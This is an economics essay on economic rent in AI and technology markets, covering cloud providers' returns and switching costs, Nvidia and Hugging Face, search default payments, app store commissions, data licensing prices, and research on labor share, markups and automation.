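AWS's $40 billion profit in 2024 was a 30 percent return on capital, which implies that it used about $133 billion of capital. If investors required a 14 percent return, they would need about $19 billion of that profit, leaving $21 billion of rent. Even if all of AWS's assets count as capital, the rent is more than $18 billion. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, earned a return on capital of over 20 percent in each of the last three years. The larger Microsoft division that also sells server and database software earned over 45 percent for seven years.

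Some of this may be a reward for entering early and succeeding. Google lost about $12 billion on its cloud business between 2020 and 2022 and first made a profit in 2023, so an average across all three companies would be lower. But AWS has earned more than its cost of capital every year since 2015, which is a long time for a quasi-rent to last.

The results also depend on how long companies assume their servers last. Google's cloud business had a loss equal to 11 percent of its revenue in 2022 under its old accounting, but 7 percent after it assumed that servers last six years instead of four. AWS and Microsoft have changed their assumptions too.

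Microsoft and AWS both disputed the CMA's estimate of their cost of capital. Microsoft argued that it and Amazon make up about 10 percent of the main American share index, which distorts any comparison between their shares and the market. AWS wanted the CMA to use figures for Amazon alone. When the CMA tried that, the top of its estimated range rose only to 14.6 percent. AWS's returns over the past ten years exceeded even the cost of capital AWS proposed.

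The companies also rejected the overall conclusion. In Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025), AWS accuses the CMA of ignoring "clear evidence of robust competition" in IT services, and Microsoft objects that the proposed remedies leave out Google. The companies could still be earning a rent even though some cloud prices have fallen and customers clearly find these services useful, with British spending growing by nearly 30 percent a year from 2020.

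This rent comes mostly from ordinary cloud services rather than AI. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers and that most users of specialized AI chips were model developers. It expects AI to become more important in customers' choice of provider.

### What keeps customers from leaving

Fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch providers each year. One reason is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. Customers who switch also have to retrain their staff and adapt software built around their old provider's tools.

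Suppose a customer spends £100,000 a year on a service, needs it for five more years, and would have to pay £50,000 to switch providers. The current provider can charge almost £10,000 a year more than an equally good competitor without losing the customer.

Providers know this, so they compete for new customers with discounts and free credits. If a new customer receives £50,000 in credits, the provider has given away in advance everything it will gain from the switching cost, and earns no rent over the whole relationship. The CMA examined these credits and decided they were not currently harming competition. AWS's and Microsoft's returns suggest that they have kept some of the gain.

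Microsoft has another advantage because many companies depend on its other software. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. Suppose Microsoft charges its cloud customers 10 for the software and 20 for computing, but charges AWS 16 for the same software. If AWS's computing also costs 20, AWS must charge at least 36 to cover its costs, so Microsoft can raise its total price from 30 to 35 and still be cheaper. The extra 5 comes from Microsoft's power over software but appears in its accounts as cloud profit.

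The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose to rely on voluntary changes for now. AWS and Microsoft give British customers at least 180 days to move their data to another provider without egress fees, under the terms in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). They also promised to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds, and to connect their data centers directly to each other's and Google's.

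The EU went further on fees, with a law that bans switching charges from January 2027. If switching remains rare after that, technical barriers probably mattered more than the fees. The European Commission has also opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as "gatekeepers" in cloud computing, which would subject them to stricter rules.

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licensing, so it began a separate investigation into the company's business software. In October 2026, it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) describes concerns about switching barriers, bundling and whether rivals can compete with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Earlier, 25 organizations had supported the designation, according to *Overwhelming support for Microsoft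 SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026). One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, put the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year, but its members include Google, which has an interest in a high estimate.

AI may reduce the cost of switching cloud providers, because much of that cost is programmers' work. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work to some degree. If the cost in the example fell from £50,000 to £5,000, the provider could overcharge by only £1,000 a year. But a company that has spent years adapting an AI assistant to its procedures may find the assistant as hard to replace as its cloud.

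### Cloud companies' contracts with AI developers

AI developers can become locked in too. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based partly on documents the agency had ordered companies to provide. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total.

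In return for investing in AI developers, the cloud companies received ownership stakes, a share of revenue in some cases, and certain rights over the developers' decisions. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The FTC's staff worried that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and that cloud companies could see confidential information about developers whose products compete with their own. They also warned that other AI companies might struggle to get chips and skilled engineers. The staff's report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

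The terms have since become less restrictive. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025. In October it gave up the right to match other providers' offers, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Anthropic now has large contracts with several suppliers.

Successful developers therefore seem to have enough bargaining power to avoid depending on one cloud. This limits the monopoly rent that any single provider can charge, but developers can still face a scarcity rent when every provider is short of chips.

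### Inquiries into Nvidia

The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes questions about Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and whether it has pressured buyers. Officials are also examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company.

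According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials want to know whether Nvidia offers customers more chips if they also buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. This question matters especially for measuring rent, because Nvidia could collect some of the rent from scarce chips through the prices of other products. Suppose a chip is worth $40,000 to a customer, Nvidia charges $30,000, and there are too few chips for everyone. Nvidia could raise the price by $10,000, or give priority to customers who pay up to $10,000 extra for its networking equipment.

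Nvidia would collect the same rent either way, but the second approach would hide part of it in the price of other products. It would also take sales from competing makers of networking equipment. If they left the market, Nvidia could earn a monopoly rent on networking even after the chip shortage ended.

An investigation is not evidence that Nvidia does this, and it may never lead to a lawsuit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that France's competition authority said in July its own Nvidia inquiry was almost complete. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) identifies another possible case, over financing Nvidia arranges to help neoclouds buy its chips.

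### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers find and share open-weight models, for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The price contains the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, 129303, so it is a less precise valuation than it looks. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and over 200,000 companies use it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

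Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia chips.

If Nvidia's investors require a 10 percent annual return, buying the site must bring in about $1.3 billion a year. That is 0.4 percent of Nvidia's operating profit at its current pace, so a small increase in chip sales could pay for the site without charging its users. Nvidia may want free models to be easy to find, which benefits both chip sellers and model users.

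But Nvidia could also increase its sales by making models work better on its own chips than on competitors' chips. Banning competitors would break its promise, but small differences in software support or search results might be enough. Developers can copy open-weight models to another site, so Nvidia would probably have more power to influence their choices than to charge for access.

### The price of being the default

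In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly. The case provides unusually good evidence of what access to users is worth. In 2021, Google paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. This was about 18 percent of its search revenue and nearly four times all its other search costs combined. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

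People can change their default search engine in a few steps, but most don't. Google estimated in 2020 that without the default on Apple devices, it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads, and $28 billion to $33 billion in net revenue. By that estimate, the default was worth much more to Google than it paid Apple for it.

Google could keep the difference between what the default was worth to it and what it paid Apple because Apple had no equally good alternative. Suppose the default is worth 50 to Google and 15 to its best competitor. Google needs to pay only slightly more than 15 and keeps almost 35. If the competitor improves until the default is worth 45 to it, Google has to pay at least 45. Better competition between search engines or AI assistants could move most of the rent to Apple without giving users anything.

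In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help run Apple's assistant, Siri. Apple had reportedly planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, one twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search. The two payments aren't directly comparable, partly because Siri doesn't bring in search advertising. Still, several developers could have supplied Apple with a good model, whereas only Apple can sell the default search position on an iPhone.

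In September 2025, Mehta refused to ban the payments or to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He feared that banning the payments would hurt browser makers and phone companies, and noted that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than most earlier search companies. He did ban exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, limit default contracts to one year, and order Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

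Yearly contracts give AI developers more chances to bid for default placement. But Apple can also raise its price every year if several well-funded developers want the same placement. Users benefit only if the bidders improve their products or the phone makers use some of the money to lower phone prices.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states that joined the case argue that Google is still "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct. In MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google replies that it won customers by competing on the merits, which is legal. Law360's *DOJ,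 Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

### App stores and cloud marketplaces

Apple's standard commission on digital sales through iPhone apps has been 30 percent, or 15 percent for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year. At these rates, Apple receives $6 a month from a $20 monthly chatbot subscription in the first year and $3 a month afterwards.

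In October 2025, the British Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in *Kent v Apple* that a competitive commission on app purchases would have been 17.5 percent. By that estimate, Apple overcharges the seller of a $20 app by $2.50 when it takes 30 percent. The tribunal also found that developers passed half of the overcharge on to customers. Apple disputes the ruling, and any estimate of a competitive price in a market without competition is uncertain.

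AI developers can avoid some of these commissions by selling subscriptions on their own websites. In April 2025, a US court ordered Apple to let apps in its US store link to outside payment pages and barred it from charging a commission on those sales. An appeals court later allowed Apple to seek some payment for them. Business customers usually buy directly from the developer or through a cloud company, so app stores matter less for them.

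Cloud marketplaces charge ordinary software companies much less. Amazon's standard fee on business software subscriptions has been 3 percent or less since 2024, probably because a business can easily buy from the seller directly.

Cloud companies keep a much larger part of the price when they run the AI model themselves. Under terms that journalists reported in 2025, Microsoft gave OpenAI about 20 percent of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft kept the rest but paid for the computing, so if the computing cost $40 for every $100 of sales, Microsoft had about $40 left. OpenAI also paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its own revenue. These shares were partly a return on Microsoft's early investment, so they overstate what a cloud company could charge merely for access to its customers.

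### What developers pay for data

AI developers also need text, images and other data to train their models. Most licenses are confidential, but journalists and courts have disclosed some of the payments.

| Who is paying whom | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to News Corp (2024) | Up to $250 million over five years, partly in credits | News articles |
| Google to Reddit (2024) | About $60 million a year | Users' posts |
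| Amazon to the New York Times (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | News articles and recipes |
| Microsoft to HarperCollins (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years | Books whose authors agree |
| Anthropic to authors and publishers (2025) | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book | Settlement over pirated copies |

These amounts are small for AI companies. The News Corp deal costs OpenAI at most $50 million a year, or 0.4 percent of its 2025 revenue. The first three licenses together cost at most $135 million a year, and Anthropic spent that much on computing every 30 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

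Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is much larger. It was more than a quarter of the company's annual revenue when Anthropic agreed to it. By the third quarter of 2026, it equaled about 9 percent of that quarter's revenue and 15 percent of that quarter's spending on computing.

The settlement is also weak evidence of the market price of a book. Judge William Alsup had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a developer could buy a printed copy, scan it and train on it without a license. The $3,000 was mainly the cost of settling a piracy claim. Other judges have been less sympathetic to developers, and authors could charge more if training itself required permission.

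### Why data usually earns little rent

Economists call data nonrival because one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Every developer can train on the same encyclopedia, while a chip can work for only one customer at a time. Copying data costs almost nothing once somebody has collected it, so if two sellers have equally useful archives, a price war can push the price close to zero.

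The owner of a single work has little bargaining power because leaving one novel out of millions of books hardly changes an AI model, even if the books together are extremely valuable. An organization that negotiated for all authors could charge far more by threatening to withhold everything. Its members would then collect a monopoly rent rather than a payment for what each book adds.

Data can be worth more when sold exclusively because it gives one developer an advantage. Suppose a hospital group's records would bring a developer $100 million a year if no competitor had them. If two developers had the records, competition would pass most of the benefit to customers, and each developer would gain only $20 million a year. The group could charge up to $100 million a year for exclusive access but at most $40 million a year if it sold to both, although patients and other customers would probably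 be better off if both developers had the data.

Some data owners can also charge repeatedly because they keep producing new data. A developer that has copied Reddit's old posts still needs access to new ones to keep its model up to date. Reddit sells access to both Google and OpenAI, so its income depends on producing new data rather than on giving one buyer an advantage.

Data from a company's own customers may be more valuable than any data it can license. In the search case, Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined. Google uses people's clicks to improve its results, which attracts more users and produces more clicks. The court therefore ordered Google to share some of this data. An AI developer may benefit in the same way from seeing which answers its customers accept.

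Synthetic data, which AI models generate, limits what data owners can charge. It works best where a computer can check the answers. Suppose experts charge $100 to write a correct solution to a programming problem, while a model's attempts cost $0.05 each and one in ten succeeds. A correct solution from the model then costs $0.50 on average. Even if checking the answers adds several dollars, developers have little reason to pay an expert $100.

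Most of that money then goes to whoever supplies the computing rather than to the people who write the solutions. Synthetic data is a poor substitute for facts that a model can't work out or check, such as yesterday's election results or how patients responded to a new drug. Owners of records of such facts could keep earning a rent, as long as no one else can collect the same facts.

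## National statistics on profits, wages and land

National statistics, unlike competition inquiries, include the many firms that earn no rent. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that labor's share of income in the United States fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low in data going back to 1947, while companies made record profits, equal to 14.9 percent of GDP. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind these figures largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring and investment in equipment.

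### Checking the record

The 52.8 percent matches the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but the agency has since revised it upward. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a record low of 53.0 percent for the third quarter, so the second-quarter figure must now be higher than that. The cost and price indexes in the same release imply about 53.4 percent for the second quarter. The first-quarter figure has fallen from the 54.1 percent that Hiring Lab initially reported to 53.7 percent.

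The long decline is much larger than these revisions. Labor's share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So about 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT came out, which supports Daco. Productivity growth has not been unusual either, averaging 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as since 1947.

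The latest drop may owe more to oil than to AI. In the second quarter, the prices businesses received rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, while their labor cost per unit of output rose at 1.9 percent. Roytburg attributes that period's inflation to oil. Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that fossil fuel industry profits grew by 590 percent between 2019 and that quarter, compared with 303 percent for makers of computers and electronics.

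The size of labor's share also depends on the total it is measured against. The table adds two broader measures, one from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) and one calculated from the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026).

| Labor income as a share of | Share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Output of nonfarm businesses | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | Includes an estimate for the self-employed; leaves out government and owner-occupied homes |
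| Gross domestic income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Employees only, whole economy |
| National income | 61.5%, third quarter of 2025 | Employees only, after subtracting depreciation |

The second measure is on course for its first full year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. But the third was 61.4 percent in 2022 and barely changed over the first three years of the generative AI boom. Depreciation matters because companies are buying more equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. The money spent replacing it lowers labor's share of gross income without making any owner richer.

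The estimate of how self-employed income divides between labor and capital is another weak point. If a self-employed plumber earns $100,000 and an employee would earn $60,000 for the same hours, the agency counts $60,000 as labor income and $40,000 as capital income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the published decline in the labor share up to that time to how statisticians made this estimate.

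The evidence for record profits is stronger. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. Baker puts after-tax profits at 12.2 percent of GDP, up from 10.7 percent in late 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. Lower corporate taxes explain some of the increase since 2000.

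AI may account for a noticeable part of the most recent increase. Nvidia's operating profit roughly doubled in a year, adding about $155 billion at an annual rate, or 0.5 percent of American GDP. That comparison is rough because Nvidia also sells abroad and pays tax on its profits.

### Separating rent from the cost of capital

To separate rent from the return that investors require, economists subtract an estimate of what capital costs and call the remainder pure profit:

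pure profit = output − labor income − capital × (required return + depreciation rate)

Suppose businesses produce 100, pay workers 60, and use capital worth 200 that loses 6 percent of its value a year. That leaves 28 after wages and depreciation, and how much of it is economic rent depends on the return investors require.

| Required return | Cost of capital, with depreciation | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|
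| 5% | 22 | 18 |
| 7% | 26 | 14 |
| 10% | 32 | 8 |
| 14% | 40 | 0 |

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) applied this method to American nonfinancial companies from 1984 to 2014, basing the required return mainly on bond yields. Labor's share of their output fell by about 7 percentage points, and the share that covered the cost of capital fell by about as much. Pure profit rose from roughly 2 to 16 percent of output. If companies had only replaced workers with machines, they should have spent more on capital, so Barkai's result suggests weaker competition instead.

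But bond yields fell a long way over those thirty years, and the table shows that a lower required return raises pure profit even if nothing changes inside any company. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2019), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, extended the calculation for American businesses back to 1960. They found that pure profit measured this way was even higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years, and that it had a strong negative correlation with interest rates. Changes in market power are unlikely to explain this pattern, because companies would have had to gain it whenever interest rates fell.

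Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore call the remainder "factorless income" and consider two other explanations. Companies may own capital that statisticians miss, such as know-how and brands. This could account for the whole remainder in recent decades, but in the 1960s the missing capital would have had to be more than half of all capital. Alternatively, investors may require a much higher return from companies than bond yields suggest. Karabarbounis and Neiman find this explanation the most promising, although they accept that changes over time in the gap between the two returns still need explaining.

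Barkai's calculation shows that returns on company capital have moved away from bond yields since the 1980s. The whole gap can be called rent only if we know that investors didn't demand more for risk. The British cloud inquiry avoided much of this problem by estimating the required return from share prices, and Amazon's returns were still far above it. Barkai's result for the whole American economy is less certain.

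### Markups

Another approach avoids the cost of capital by estimating markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, used the accounts of publicly traded American companies since 1955. Accounts don't reveal the cost of one more unit, so they estimated it from

markup = (percentage rise in output from 1 percent more inputs) × sales / direct costs

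"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" reports that the average markup rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The typical company's markup hardly changed, and most of the increase came from companies whose markups were already high. Average profit rose much less than markups, from about 1 to 8 percent of sales, because overheads grew as well.

Suppose 1 percent more inputs gives 0.85 percent more output. A company with sales of $100 and direct costs of $70 then has a markup of 21 percent. If its direct costs fall to $53 and it spends the other $17 on marketing and research, its markup rises to 60 percent but its profit stays the same. *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (Traina 2018) counted marketing and management among the costs that vary with output, and found only a modest increase in markups since the 1980s. Some of those costs are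 overheads, so the true increase probably lies between the two estimates.

Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*. The formula requires the response of physical output to inputs, but company accounts usually record only revenue. A company with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so its revenue grows by less than its output. If researchers use revenue instead of output, the formula gives a markup of zero for any company that maximizes its profit, whatever its market power. De Loecker and colleagues try to correct for prices, but their critics doubt that accounts contain enough information to do so.

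### Superstar firms

The labor share can also fall without any company cutting its own. Suppose one company pays workers 70 percent of the value it produces and another pays 40 percent. If each produces half of the total value, the overall labor share is 55 percent. If the second company grows until it produces 80 percent of the total, the overall labor share drops to 46 percent.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses American census data covering six broad sectors from 1982 to 2012. It found that most of the decline in labor's share came from sales moving to companies with low labor shares, and that the decline was larger in industries where sales became more concentrated. In the average retail industry, the four largest companies' share of sales rose from about 15 to 30 percent.

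This fits the markup results, in which a few companies at the top also drive the average. But superstar firms may have grown because customers can compare prices more easily and choose the most efficient seller. Such a company earns a rent on its lower costs, as the owner of Ricardo's best land does, and customers may still pay less than before. If it later uses its size to keep competitors out, the rent becomes a monopoly rent, but census data on sales and wages would look much the same.

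Daco expects AI to concentrate gains in this way, at least at first. In the 1990s, a few technology companies made the investments and took the early gains, which were largely quasi-rents. Cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy. Wages followed, which was possible because companies still needed workers to use the software.

### Housing and land

*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) measures capital's share of income in the G7 economies since 1948, after subtracting depreciation. Capital's share grew over the whole period, but the entire increase came from housing, whose share rose from roughly 3 percent of income around 1950 to nearly 10 percent. The share going to all other capital fell until the 1970s and then recovered.

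Much of this income never changes hands. Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. If a home would rent for $20,000 a year, and upkeep and depreciation come to $8,000, they count the owner as earning $12,000 from capital.

Land prices suggest that a large part of housing income is scarcity rent. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) collects house prices in 14 rich countries back to 1870. Inflation-adjusted prices changed little until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. Land accounted for about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War, and construction costs for most of the rest. The paper suggests that railways and cars had kept prices down by bringing more land within reach of cities, and that this effect later faded. Some of the scarcity comes from planning rules, which governments could change.

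Housing explains little of the American decline from 63.9 to 53.0 percent, because that series leaves out owner-occupied homes. Both findings can be true. In the business sector, the dispute is about how much of the income workers lost became pure profit. In the economy as a whole, landowners have also gained, while companies still needed nearly everyone's work.

### Rents that workers lose

Workers can earn rents too. A unionized welder might earn $35 an hour but only $26 elsewhere, so $9 of the wage is rent. If a machine can do the job for $30, the employer saves $5 an hour by switching to it and the welder loses $9. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because it uses $30 of resources to free a worker who would produce only $26 elsewhere.

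Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms tend to automate high-rent jobs because the rent makes them expensive. They tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect the best jobs for people with similar skills. They also identified high-rent jobs more directly, from pay differences between industries, how much pay people lost after a layoff, and how rarely they quit. Exposed groups moved out of these jobs faster than other workers.

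On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that the loss of this extra pay, or rent, accounts for about a fifth of that. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent from 1980 to 2016, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain.

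Owners may therefore gain much less than workers lose. The employer in the example gets at most $5 of the welder's $9, and competition may force it to pass that on to customers. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the extra pay in each job is fixed. If the welder instead accepted $29 to keep the job, the employer wouldn't buy the machine, and $6 an hour would move from worker to owner with no waste. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that American workers have lost rents to shareholders in roughly this way, as unions weakened and companies came under pressure to cut labor costs. Profits can then rise without any company gaining power over its customers.

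### Has capitalism turned into rent collection?

Some writers see these trends as a change of economic system. *Rentier Capitalism* (2020), by the geographer Brett Christophers, describes an economy dominated by people who control scarce assets, from land to patents and digital platforms. The economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand go further and speak of "technofeudalism". Varoufakis argues that people who use online platforms add to the owners' capital without being paid. Durand emphasizes that information costs almost nothing to copy, so whoever controls it can charge for it without producing more.

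Norris and Espinosa, in *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI*, reply that technology companies earn ordinary capitalist profits. Marx, much like Ricardo, used "rent" to mean payment for natural things that nobody made, whereas people built the servers and wrote the software. They also point out that the industry depends heavily on labor. American companies that design computer systems employ about 1.6 million computer specialists and get 97 percent of their sales from labor services. The critic Evgeny Morozov (2022), in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, adds that the largest platforms spend huge sums on research and equipment, which feudal lords, who lived off their land, did not need to do.

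Part of this dispute is about what counts as rent. Norris and Espinosa accept that large technology companies have made unusually high profits for a long time. Economists define any lasting profit above the cost of capital as rent, even if people built the asset that earns it. But low copying costs don't prove Durand's case, because the price also has to cover the cost of making the first copy. If AI wrote the software and ran the servers, the argument based on the industry's many workers would no longer apply.

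### Rents earned abroad

National statistics can also miss a rent because it belongs to another country. Roytburg cites customs data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano, which show American net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, rising from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion in mid-2026. The GDP calculation counts an imported server as investment, then subtracts the same amount as an import. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, with most of the money going on imports.

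If a Korean memory maker earns a rent of $40 on a $100 server, that $40 appears in Korea's profits. The U.S. import bill overstates what foreigners keep, because the price of a server assembled abroad includes the margin of Nvidia, an American company. Adding up profits across countries would help trace these rents, but international companies can choose where to report their profits.

### Measuring rent with less labor

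American workers still receive more than half of business output, and most customers still pay out of wages. Current data therefore can't show whether labor's share will fall to zero, as most growth models of full automation predict, or who could buy the output if it did. Labor's share fell by 11 points in a generation, and economists still disagree about how much of that loss became rent.

That disagreement would probably get worse as automation advanced. When capital is worth twice a year's output, as in the earlier example, an error of one percentage point in the required return changes measured pure profit by 2 percent of output. If machines did all the work and capital were worth six times a year's output, the same error would change it by 6 percent of output. Statisticians could then easily miss a rent equal to 5 percent of output, or report one that didn't exist.
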